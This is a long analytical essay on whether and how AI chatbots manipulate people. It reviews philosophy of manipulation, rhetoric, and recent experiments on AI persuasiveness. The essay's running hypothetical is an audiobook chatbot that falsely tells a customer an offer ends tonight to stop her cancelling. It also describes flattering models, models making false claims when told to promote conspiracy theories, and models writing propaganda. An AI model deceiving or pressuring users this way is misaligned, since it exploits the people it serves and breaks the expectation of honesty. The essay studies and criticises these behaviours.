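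Lawyers may not need any of these, because a court can impute an intention to an AI system without looking inside the model. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several ways to do so: from the system's designers, the product's purpose, the user, or its foreseeable effects. The paper concedes that this gets more complicated when a system acts independently of its designers.

### One sentence, five definitions

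If nobody can establish the model's intention, it matters whether manipulation requires one. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) reviews philosophers' main definitions of manipulation and defends one that does not require intention. The table applies these definitions, and the four marks of manipulation that Carroll and colleagues discuss, to the chatbot's false statement that the half-price offer ends tonight.

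| What makes influence manipulative | The false deadline |
|---|---|
| The target is unaware of it | Manipulation, unless she sees through it |
| It bypasses her reasoning | Partly: it discourages checking, but if she believes it she has a reason to hurry |
| The influencer intends to trick her | Manipulation only if the model can intend something |
| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm | Covert; incentive and harm debatable; intent unknown |
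| It aims at an effect, and the aim of showing her reasons does not explain the means | Manipulation |

Hidden influence is probably the most popular criterion for manipulation, but it misses obvious cases. Klenk's example is a subscription that is easy to start and exhausting to cancel, whose victims know exactly what is being done to them. The criterion is also morally unattractive, because it implies that the remedy is for customers to get better at spotting manipulation, which puts less pressure on the company to stop.

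The bypassing criterion is no better. Someone can use charm or peer pressure to manipulate people without bypassing their reasoning. Everyone also accepts a good deal of testimony without thinking it through, and without being manipulated.

Trickery is a more promising criterion and works well for fraud, but it fails when nobody intends to trick anyone. Some website owners use software that tests several designs on visitors and automatically installs the one that sells the most. That design may be thoroughly manipulative, even though the owner only wanted sales and never looked at how it produced them. The audiobook company is in much the same position.

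Carroll and colleagues do not combine their four marks into a definition, because each one causes problems. They say a model has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raised its reward in training. The audiobook company never trained the model, so keeping a subscriber never raised its reward, though the developer presumably rewarded it for following instructions like the company's. The deadline harmed the woman only if she would have been better off without it, and she might enjoy the novels. They think covertness is probably required, since they count influence as persuasion when the person knows about it and accepts it. Intent is the hardest to place. A definition without it will cover flukes, such as a harmful reply that a system produces once while trying things at random, but there is no agreed way to measure intent.

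Philosophers who define manipulation without reference to intent need another way to rule out accidental influence. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, an essay by Pepp, Sterken and colleagues, describes a man called Daniel. Somebody's behaviour makes him suddenly want to get drunk and relive the early excitement of an old relationship. The behaviour bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person has not manipulated him. Pepp, Sterken and colleagues still favour an intention-free view, but they have to refine it to handle this case.

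Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, uses the idea of function to define manipulation. A page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of locking customers in, which explains why the page is as it is, whether or not anyone intended it. Manipulation is influence that has a function of this kind and whose means are not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the target. Klenk calls this the indifference view, because manipulators don't care whether their method shows people any reasons. On this view Daniel's acquaintance is not manipulating him, since the behaviour is not explained by its effect on him. The false deadline is manipulation if it was there to keep her, but not if it was a pure accident of word choice. The prompt told the model to keep her, and even if the model was only copying advertisements, copywriters put deadlines in those because they sell.

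The view is demanding. Klenk borrows the case of a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes, and who would drop them if something else worked better. Klenk counts her as a manipulator. By the same reasoning, a model that mentioned the six credits only because doing so keeps subscribers was manipulating the woman, even though the fact was true and relevant. That seems harsh, and Klenk acknowledges the danger of defining manipulation so broadly that generative AI systems count as manipulative in general.

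As a possible remedy, he suggests comparing the method actually used with the one a speaker would have chosen to reveal reasons. A chatbot trying only to help her decide would still have mentioned the credits. It would have left out the deadline, and might have added that she had hardly listened to a book since the summer. This comparison depends mostly, but not entirely, on what was said. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation, so no filter based only on the words can reliably detect manipulation. The statement about the deadline would also be innocent if the offer really did end that night and the chatbot mentioned it to inform her.

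When Klenk wrote *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, a customer-service model optimised to increase sales was a possible future use. Developers have since trained models on users' approval, and companies can put a sales target in a prompt, so the indifference view now applies to ordinary products.

### Whether a model can be blamed

A model might manipulate someone and still not be to blame. Small children can manipulate their parents, and people don't seriously blame them for it. Hinton denies that a machine is a moral agent and holds that it can mirror virtue without having any. Considering the usual conditions for blame one at a time is more informative, because current models meet some of them better than others.

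A party should be blamed only if it understands what it is doing. The chatbot's instructions included the terms of the offer, which had no deadline, so in one sense it had the information it needed. The experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that models can often use such information. GPT-4o dropped most of its false claims when told to argue truthfully, which would have been hard if it could not tell true claims from false ones. Whether a model also understands why lying to a customer is wrong is much more disputed. It can explain this fluently, but that is weak evidence of understanding because its training data contains many such explanations.

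The next condition is control, and the evidence for it is also mixed. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theories it was told to promote, so a model can disobey a deployer in a way that resembles acting on a principle. OpenAI presumably trained it to do so, but people also get their principles from somewhere. This control is inconsistent, however. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's claims were false under the same instructions, and even a single model may by chance be honest on one occasion and dishonest on another. An ability to do otherwise that depends on chance is not the kind that makes a person blameworthy.

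Blame also assumes a party that can answer for what it did and put it right, and current models clearly fall short of this. If the woman asks why the chatbot mentioned tonight, she will get an answer, but Hinton notes that machines keep no record of how they reached a decision, so the answer may be little better than a guess. The chatbot can apologise, but apologising doesn't change the model's internal numbers, and the next customer may get the same deadline. It could refund her only if the audiobook company had given it access to the billing system, and the money would be the company's. Similarly, OpenAI, not GPT-4o, had to stop the model's flattery.

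This last shortfall has little to do with intelligence. A far more capable model that understood everything about deadlines would still own nothing and have no standing to change its own training, unless people decided otherwise.

### The duties developers write for their models

Hinton also remarks that "if a responsibility is assigned then the responsibility exists". That can't be right about blame, since nobody becomes blameworthy just because others blame them. It is more plausible about duties, which people assign to one another all the time and which developers already write down for their models.

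OpenAI describes most of its *Model Spec* as "direct instructions to the model". The instructions are ranked, starting with root rules that nobody can override in a conversation, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from deployers (whom OpenAI calls developers), instructions from users, and guidelines that context alone can set aside. The model has to work out which instructions apply and which conflict with a higher one, much as a junior employee would. The same document calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool".

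OpenAI's wording on manipulation treats the model as both an instrument and a speaker. One of the company's red lines is a promise not to allow anyone to use its models for targeted or scaled manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. This gives the duty to the company and treats the model as an instrument. But OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours in the first version, which makes sense only as an order to something that might try. When OpenAI announced a revised version, it wrote that its models should behave like "a high-integrity human assistant" and avoid steering users with an agenda.

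Read literally, the original default would have discouraged the model from making even the honest point about the credits if the woman had already decided to cancel. The revised rule against having an agenda allows that point, but it is hard to reconcile with a deployer that has an agenda and whose instructions outrank the customer's. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know what a deployer has told the model, and that users and deployers may want different things. It commits to being open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour in ChatGPT but only encourages other businesses to do the same, so the woman on the audiobook website has no such assurance.

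Anthropic goes further in addressing the model as a party with a character of its own. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, it tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The false deadline fails this check because it would stop working if Claude disclosed it, while the credits would still work. Anthropic's check is about how the model should conduct itself, whereas OpenAI's red line is mainly about what people may do with a model.

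Neither text proves that a model complies with it, and OpenAI admits that the models it sells do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the document as a public framework that people outside the company can understand and help shape. Because it is public, they can at least compare the models' behaviour with it.

### Blaming the product

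Focusing on the model's conduct may benefit the companies that develop and deploy it. If a model invents a deadline to pressure someone, a developer that told it not to manipulate anyone can treat this as disobedience, and the deployer can say that the AI did it. The public would then be angry with the model, which cannot be fined, rather than with the companies.

Carroll and colleagues write that in attributing intent to a system, they are "emphatically *not* absolving designers" of responsibility for its safety. This is consistent because a model's duties are instructions from the company that trained it, so when the model breaks them, the most likely explanation is that the training did not work. Any blame the model bears also doesn't reduce the company's, just as two people who steal a piano together are each to blame for the whole theft.

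A definition of manipulation that requires intent is more useful to a company that wants to avoid blame. If nobody at either company meant to deceive this customer and the model cannot intend anything, that definition implies that no manipulation took place. On Klenk's view, the customer was manipulated whatever anyone intended, and the companies have to explain why they did not prevent it.

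## The message and the way it is delivered

If the audiobook company had printed the same reply on a card, or a member of staff had typed it, the woman would still have read about her credits, the novels and the offer that ended that night, and she might well have stayed. If so, the power to persuade her lay in the message's facts, wording and length, and in how quickly it arrived. This account is well suited to experiments because researchers can change either the message or its source while keeping the other the same.

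### Speech as a drug

Gorgias, a Sicilian teacher of rhetoric in the fifth century BC, gave the account its most extreme form. His *Encomium of Helen* defends Helen of Troy, whom the Greeks blamed for the Trojan War because she had left her husband for Paris. Gorgias argues that she left because the gods willed it, Paris took her by force, Paris persuaded her, or she fell in love, and that she is innocent in every case. He excuses her if she was persuaded because speech is "a powerful master", as Bychkov and Sheppard (2012) translate it in *Gorgias*, and can end fear, take away sorrow and create joy. This case seems the hardest of the four to excuse, since people usually hold adults responsible for what they let others talk them into.

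In the *Encomium of Helen*, Gorgias compares speech to a drug. Some drugs end an illness and others end a life. Similarly, some speeches cause grief, pleasure or courage, while others bewitch the soul. He points to the law courts, where a skilfully written speech can sway a crowd without being true. He argues that if a speech persuaded Helen, she was unlucky and did nothing wrong.

A drug's effect depends on its ingredients and dose, and much less on who hands it over. If speech resembles a drug, the content and quantity of a message should matter much more than its source. Gorgias still gives the source some role, because he says that the man who persuaded Helen did wrong, as if he had used force. He also treats all persuasion alike. He would excuse the woman with the audiobooks for believing the false deadline, which seems right, but he would also have to call her helpless against the point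 about her credits, even though she could have checked and dismissed it.

### Form

Karlyn Kohrs Campbell presented a more moderate view at the 2003 conference in Evanston and published it in 2005 as *Agency: Promiscuous and Protean*. She makes five claims about rhetorical agency. It is communal, since speakers depend on a language and on circumstances that both enable and limit them. Authors "invent" it, but an author is only a "point of articulation", where material already in circulation comes together. It emerges in craft and takes effect through form. Finally, it is "perverse", by which she means ambiguous and open to reversal.

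The claim about form is the most relevant to chatbots. A form is a pattern that an audience recognises and knows how to respond to, such as a eulogy, a sermon or a limited-time offer. Customers who see a limited-time offer know they are supposed to hurry. The audiobook chatbot's reply had this form, so it could pressure a customer even if nobody at either company meant it to.

Campbell tests her claims on a difficult case, the speech that Sojourner Truth, a former slave, gave at a woman's rights convention in Akron, Ohio, in 1851. Frances Gage, a white woman, wrote the best-known text of the speech twelve years later and gave Truth a heavy Southern dialect that she probably did not speak. Readers have found the text powerful ever since. Its effect therefore does not depend on Truth having said those words, though it probably depends on readers believing that she did, because few people would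 quote it as a speech by Gage.

### Rules that make an argument

Software has its own forms of persuasion. Ian Bogost, who studies video games, introduced the term "procedural rhetoric" in *Persuasive Games* (2007) for persuasion through "rule-based representations and interactions" instead of words or pictures. In a game about running a city, for example, residents might leave whenever the player raises taxes. Even if nobody in the game mentions economics, a person who plays it for a month may come to believe that taxes ruin cities. Players will find this hard to dispute because they see residents leave but don't see the rule that makes them leave.

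The audiobook company's rule about lapsing credits works in a similar way. A customer who listens less accumulates more credits, so she loses more by leaving. The rule gives her a stronger reason to stay as the service becomes less useful to her, even before a chatbot writes anything.

In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) apply the idea to the part of post-training in which people grade a model's replies. A second model learns to predict the graders' preferences, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that this second model scores highly. The graders' preferences thus become a standard for how a good answer sounds. Graders often disagree, however. OpenAI selected people who tended to agree with one another, yet they agreed only 76% of the time, and Anthropic's graders agreed 63% of the time. Users see none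 of this disagreement, only one fluent reply with no visible origin or motive, which Lodoen and Orchard call an "authorless" argument for a certain way of writing.

They find similar arguments in how people use chatbots. A search engine answers "penguins" with a list of sources that the user has to judge, while a chatbot gives a finished explanation, so its users may come to think that finding things out means asking and being told. AI companions, which never get bored or tired, may lead people to expect the same of their friends.

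This theoretical paper does not measure whether anyone's expectations have changed. It also uses the word "argument" loosely, since the graders were only choosing between replies. "Authorless" describes how the text looks to a user, because Lodoen and Orchard themselves trace the text back to the graders and the companies that instructed them. Still, they identify a pattern that an analysis of single sentences would miss. A chatbot answers at once, at any length, every time the user writes, and this may persuade people whatever the sentences are about.

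### Debaters against chatbots

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how much this pattern matters. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text with a partner, and then rated their agreement again. The discussions typically lasted about 14 minutes. The partner was either a person or one of several leading models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

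The table shows the average effect of each group of human persuaders relative to the control group, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's average effect.

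The second experiment tried to close the gap from both sides. On the human side, 43 of the debaters came back and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been chance, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

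The researchers slowed the models down and shortened their replies. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in less than a second. The constrained models waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. Their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

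The models became 4.2 points less persuasive when the researchers changed only the length and pace of their replies, and at roughly human length and pace they did no better than champion debaters. Much of the AI's advantage therefore came from volume and speed. If the models had won through cleverer arguments or a better understanding of people, they should have kept at least part of their lead in 55-word replies.

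The rules of the experiment also favoured fast writers. Participants and their partners took strict turns, could not type while they waited, and could not paste in prepared text. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed the human persuaders. A canvasser with a file of ready-made answers might do better, but that improvement would also come from speed and volume.

### How many claims, and how true

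The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues think the volume of text matters because it leaves room for facts. In an earlier paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), some of the same researchers found that post-training and prompting could both make a model more persuasive. The most effective prompt was an instruction to supply a lot of facts and evidence, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. The methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models less accurate.

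The 2026 experiments fit this explanation fairly well. An unconstrained model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for a constrained one. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the models had to be brief and slow, participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell about half as much. The models used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, so confident phrasing did not explain the result.

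But the number of claims cannot fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The constrained models made more than twice as many claims but were only as persuasive, so the debaters may have been more persuasive per claim.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think the partner had made things up. Gorgias complained that truth made little difference to juries, too. The findings are correlations, though, and participants had only a few minutes and no particular reason to check anything.

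When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was no sign that a rush of claims persuaded people more superficially than a slower conversation, or that its effect wore off faster.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, though neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The amount the AI said may not explain its larger effect. The experiment did not include a slow, brief version of the AI, and some of the same researchers had earlier found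 that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

### Taking the message apart

Another way to find out what makes a model persuasive is to remove parts of its approach one at a time. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did this in *Just the Facts*, using conversations in which a model argues people out of a conspiracy theory. Their two experiments, the first with GPT-4 and the second with GPT-5.2, involved 2,193 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, explained why they believed it, and rated its truth from 0 to 100 before and after the treatment.

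| Version of the treatment | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| Original dialogue | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
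| *Second experiment* | |
| Original dialogue | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
| Dialogue about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the treatment. Without them, the model told stories, drew analogies and appealed to feelings, for example by asking people to think of the victims and first responders of 9/11. These appeals did little to change beliefs. The instruction removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

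Brief replies in *Just the Facts* cut the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 without any detectable loss of effect, but the number of claims fell less, from about 26 to 18. This makes the result easier to reconcile with that of Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that a fall from 37 claims to 12 went with a loss of 4.2 points. If the loss depends on the ratio between the two counts, as their analysis assumes, a fall from 26 to 18 should reduce the effect by about 1.5 points. The *Just the Facts* experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, so it would probably have missed a loss of that size.

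Volume may also substitute for relevance. In *Just the Facts*, participants had explained their reasons in advance, so the model could answer those reasons directly. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims may simply raise the chance that a person meets the argument they are most receptive to. If that is right, a speaker who already knows the best argument needs fewer claims. The audiobook chatbot, which had access to the woman's account, needed only three points.

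### Wording with the facts held fixed

Facts and wording are both part of a message, and ideally an experiment would separate them. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for this. It compares R*, the average payoff a perfectly rational reader would get from the information in a model's advice, with R, the payoff real readers get from the same text. If R is lower than R*, the advice is "rhetorically misaligned", and R* − R is the value lost through the model's wording.

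The researchers then had 162 people with self-reported medical training or experience answer questions from the American medical licensing examination. After reading a model's analysis, participants could change their answers. In 2.81% of cases, averaged across eight models, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Some explained that a phrase in the analysis had caught their attention. One had correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing needed nothing done, then changed the answer after reading that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss.

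The analyses differed in content as well as wording, and some were wrong, so this does not show that wording alone changed clinical decisions. People who began with the right answer abandoned it 10.3% of the time when the model's answer was wrong and 5.6% of the time when it was right. On balance the models helped, raising overall accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%.

To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same facts to write up, then had another language model play two readers, one rational and one prone to common biases. With text from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the two simulated readers chose different answers 14.6% of the time, and the biased reader was right less often. They disagreed 1.1% of the time with text from GPT-5.1 and 0.8% with text from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wording alone therefore affected how simulated readers responded to small models' text but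 hardly affected how they responded to large models' text, and nobody has yet run the equivalent test on doctors.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to change only the wording of a message. The paper presents "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects" as two descriptions of the same data. But a patient who does not improve has not necessarily suffered an adverse effect, so a doctor who reacted differently to the two sentences could be responding rationally to different facts.

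Chatbots have some easily noticed habits of wording. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, compared three older models with people on a Reddit forum whose users invite others to change their minds. Nearly all the models' replies contained expressions of trust, often beginning with the phrase in the paper's title. Such expressions were among the rarest features of the human comments that had changed someone's mind. Yet in 83% of cases, crowdworkers judged the models' arguments more likely to succeed.

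But they were guessing what would persuade someone else, and the phrase may do more to make a reply likeable than to make it persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, the model told only to inform used far less of this rapport-building language and reduced belief just as much.

### Finding persuasion by reading the words

If the words do the persuading, software should be able to detect persuasion in the text. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) trained one program to recognise propaganda and others to find particular techniques, such as loaded language, name-calling, exaggeration, appeals to fear and "flag-waving" (appeals to national or group feeling). They then told three models from 2024 and early 2025 to write propaganda on a range of topics. The first program classified 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1.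 GPT-4o used about three times as much flag-waving as human propagandists and four times as many appeals to fear.

A standing instruction not to write propaganda had almost no effect on GPT-4o when the next message asked for it. Further training worked much better. The most effective method reduced the number of propaganda techniques in Llama's articles from about 24 to fewer than two.

The programs were less reliable with innocent text. When the researchers asked the models for articles that were not propaganda, the detector still flagged 14.4% of Llama's and 24.5% of Mistral's. The technique detectors flagged a message asking people to pray for "our state" after an earthquake, and could mistake a reporter's quotation of an insult for name-calling. These errors support Klenk's point that the same words can be manipulative in one conversation and harmless in another.

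Jose and colleagues measured how the articles were written, not whether they changed anyone's mind, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to police persuasion this way. The most persuasive messages in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were long, informative and fairly restrained. A filter for fear and flag-waving might let nearly all of them through. It would also pass "this offer ends tonight", which contains no emotive words.

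### Messages with an AI label

A critic could object to the whole account on the grounds that a text needs someone to write it and someone to read it before it can have any effect. On this view, crediting the words with persuading mistakes the means of persuasion for the persuader.

Experiments with labels seem to answer half of this objection. If persuasion depended on who the audience thinks is speaking, a notice that an AI wrote the message should change its effect. Lodoen and Orchard report that Gallegos and colleagues found messages equally persuasive with and without an AI label. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by a similar amount when people thought they were talking to a human expert. A label can still affect what people think of a message, but people can evidently dislike the source and accept the facts. Dönmez and Falenska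 cite a study of pro-vaccination messages in which people often rated AI-written ones as more persuasive, except when a label identified them as AI-written.

These results fit Gorgias's comparison of speech to a drug, which works even on patients who dislike the chemist. But the labels changed only what readers believed about the author. In each experiment, a model still composed the message, and researchers had still decided what it should argue. Likewise, the tie between the constrained models and the debaters shows that one author can replace another without changing the effect. It doesn't show that a message needs no author, just as a letter that either of two employees could have sent was still sent by one of them.

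The labels also leave out the reader's part, although how persuasive a message is depends on who reads it. In *Just the Facts*, even the single message was a reply to reasons that the participant had just written down. It would presumably have achieved little if sent to a believer in a different theory. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to a proposal and 3.7 among those who already leaned towards it. The audiobook chatbot's remark about six unused credits would have meant nothing to a customer who had none.

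Labels that name the source also differ in practice from labels that correct the content. The evidence suggests that a notice reading "written by AI" would have left the false deadline about as effective as before. A notice that the company makes the same offer every day would have removed her reason to hurry, because she would have known the deadline was false.

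## The person who is persuaded

A notice about the false deadline would help only because the woman would compare it with the chatbot's reply and reconsider whether she wanted the subscription. She had reasoned in a similar way about the original reply when she considered what six credits were worth to her. A long tradition in rhetoric holds that persuasion always requires such reasoning from the audience, so the audience does part of the persuading. This view gives users a more active role than Gorgias gave listeners, but it would also suit a company that wanted to share the blame with a customer it had misled.

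### Premises the audience supplies

Aristotle called the ordinary argument of public speaking an enthymeme. An orator, unlike a logician, leaves out premises the audience already knows. In Aristotle's example, a speaker can convince a Greek crowd that the athlete Dorieus has won a contest with a crown for its prize just by saying that he won at Olympia. Everyone knows that Olympic victors receive crowns, so each listener adds this premise and draws the conclusion.

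Scholars dispute whether an enthymeme must have a missing premise, because Aristotle seems to have cared more that such arguments start from what the audience believes. Bitzer argued in 1959 that speaker and audience construct an enthymeme together. Aristotle had also noticed that people enjoy taking part. They applaud most when they can see where an argument is going, and are pleased with themselves for anticipating the conclusion.

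The audiobook chatbot's remark about the six credits was an enthymeme, an argument that leaves the listener to supply a premise. It gave the woman a reason to stay only if she supplied the premise that it is foolish to give up something she has paid for. A customer who thought the money was gone either way would have cancelled. When the chatbot mentioned the deadline, she supplied the sensible premise that an offer ending tonight won't be there tomorrow. But the chatbot's claim that the offer ended tonight was false, which shows how a persuader can use an enthymeme to deceive someone through her own good judgement.

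The American critic Kenneth Burke thought that audiences also contribute a sense of who the speaker is. In *A Rhetoric of Motives* (1950), he argued that speakers persuade through identification, by getting listeners to feel that the speaker is like them. One of his examples is a politician who tells farmers that he was a farm boy himself. The farmers may assume that he wants what they want, even though he has given no argument about farm policy. Burke thought that patterns of words invite similar cooperation. Someone who hears that whoever controls Berlin controls Germany, and that whoever controls Germany controls Europe, can anticipate the next step and may help complete it before asking whether any of it is true. A chatbot has no such background to share with a user, but it can adopt the user's vocabulary and concerns, and many models' replies include claims to understand the user's perspective.

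Marilyn Cooper, a scholar of writing, defines individual agency as a process in which organisms act, perceive the consequences and change their own structure in response, consciously or not. She concludes that because listeners do this too, a responsible speaker treats persuasion as an invitation to people who are "always agents in persuasion", and remains open to them in return. By this definition, the woman was an agent in the conversation and the chatbot was not, because she left with a different intention while the model's internal numbers did not change.

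### Miller's theory of mutual attribution

Cooper holds that listeners are agents regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Miller argues that agency depends on what speaker and audience think of each other, a view she developed by studying machines that grade students. She informally surveyed teachers of writing and speaking about automated assessment, including an imaginary system for grading speeches. From their answers she concluded that people hesitate to recognise agency outside exchanges between humans.

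She contrasts writing with speaking in terms of performance, audience and interaction. A writer usually works alone and has to imagine the reader, while a speaker performs in front of people and can adjust to their reactions. A student who gives a speech to a grading machine therefore has nobody to adjust to.

Scholars had usually defined agency either as a capacity, which a trained orator has even when not speaking, or as an effect, which can outlast the speech. Miller places it between the two and calls it the kinetic energy of a performance, meaning that it exists only while the performance is going on. The performance generates this energy only if the speaker and listeners see each other as able to act. The speaker has to treat the listeners as people she might influence, and they have to treat her as someone with something to say. For Miller, attributing agency is also a moral judgement,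 because it acknowledges the other party as a subject. She considers automated grading rhetorically ineffective and morally problematic because people are unwilling to attribute agency to it.

In Miller's survey the machine was the audience. A chatbot is both speaker and audience, and a user might accept it in one role but not the other.

### Horse_ebooks

A Twitter account called Horse_ebooks accidentally tested whether people deny agency to machines. *The Moral Act of Attributing Agency to Nonhumans*, an essay in rhetorical theory, describes the case. A programmer launched the account in August 2010 to advertise a website that sold e-books. It posted random scraps of the books, such as "THE KNIGHT OF THE WHISTLE HE CAN DO". In February 2012 the journalist Adrian Chen reported that a program was writing the posts, and the account's following grew from 40,000 to 200,000. Fans wrote poems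 about the horse, told it they loved it and celebrated when it followed them back.

Two men, Bakkila and Bender, had bought the account in September 2011 for an art project. From then on, Bakkila chose the scraps himself and posted them at odd hours to pass for a machine. When *The New Yorker* revealed this on 24 September 2013, many followers were distraught or furious. One had "wanted to believe in the mindless spam".

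*The Moral Act of Attributing Agency to Nonhumans* treats the episode as evidence against part of Miller's theory and for another part. The followers were happy to attribute agency to a bot, which she had not expected. But they also felt betrayed when they learned who was behind it, which supports her claim that attributing agency is a moral act. (Thomas Rickert, another theorist, objects that Miller makes agency depend too heavily on human attribution.)

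The evidence against Miller is rather weak. Chen thought people liked the account because it didn't seem to be trying to say anything, so they may have valued it as a break from people who were. A person can find wisdom in tea leaves without believing the leaves are an agent. The followers also risked nothing by playing along, whereas a grading machine would have had power over the teachers' students.

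The evidence about betrayal is stronger. In April 2012 one fan wrote that a bot trying to sell books about horses had prompted some philosophical rethinking. By then a person, Bakkila, was choosing the words that impressed the fan. When followers later learned this, it could not change the effect the words had already had, but it gave many of them a reason to feel cheated.

### Arguing with a machine

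Miller's theory suggests that a machine should be a poor persuader if people won't treat it as an agent. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung that suggest the opposite. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed their partner was an AI, and others believed it was another participant. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's opinion.

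People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino explains that people who argue back have to think of reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones, and they saw little point in arguing with it.

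Three further tests support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could change its mind, and when they asked participants to try to persuade their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants received a single message they could not answer. So the AI was more persuasive because participants denied it agency as a listener. Miller's theory doesn't allow for such a one-sided arrangement.

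The participants' belief about AI had some basis. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged the model, the more forcefully its replies defended its original answer. But models can also agree with users too easily, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did, so users who argue with a model cannot be sure whether it will keep its answer or change it.

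Two other teams varied the label on an AI partner and got different results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people discussed either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts reject. The model presented itself as an AI or as an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5. The label had no detectable effect on these drops or on how often people used words that connect an argument.

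*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) tested the same approach on conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by about 7 points with the AI label and about 13 points with a human one. The researchers had expected the AI label to help because people would be less defensive with a machine. Participants also found the supposed AI less neutral than the supposed human, and more of a threat to their freedom to decide.

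| Experiment | Subject | Supposed human partner | More persuasive label | Arguing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Everyday opinions | Another participant | AI | Less with AI |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other doubtful beliefs | An expert | Neither | No clear difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | A student, journalist or trainee social worker | Human | No clear difference |

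The choice of human partner might explain part of the conflict. People enjoy winning an argument with an equal but are more likely to listen to an expert, so an expert label may discourage arguing about as much as an AI label does. But this doesn't explain why a student or trainee did better than an AI in Ballot and colleagues' experiment. They suggest that people are more wary of AI when it comes to their health, and that public attitudes to chatbots have worsened since the earlier study.

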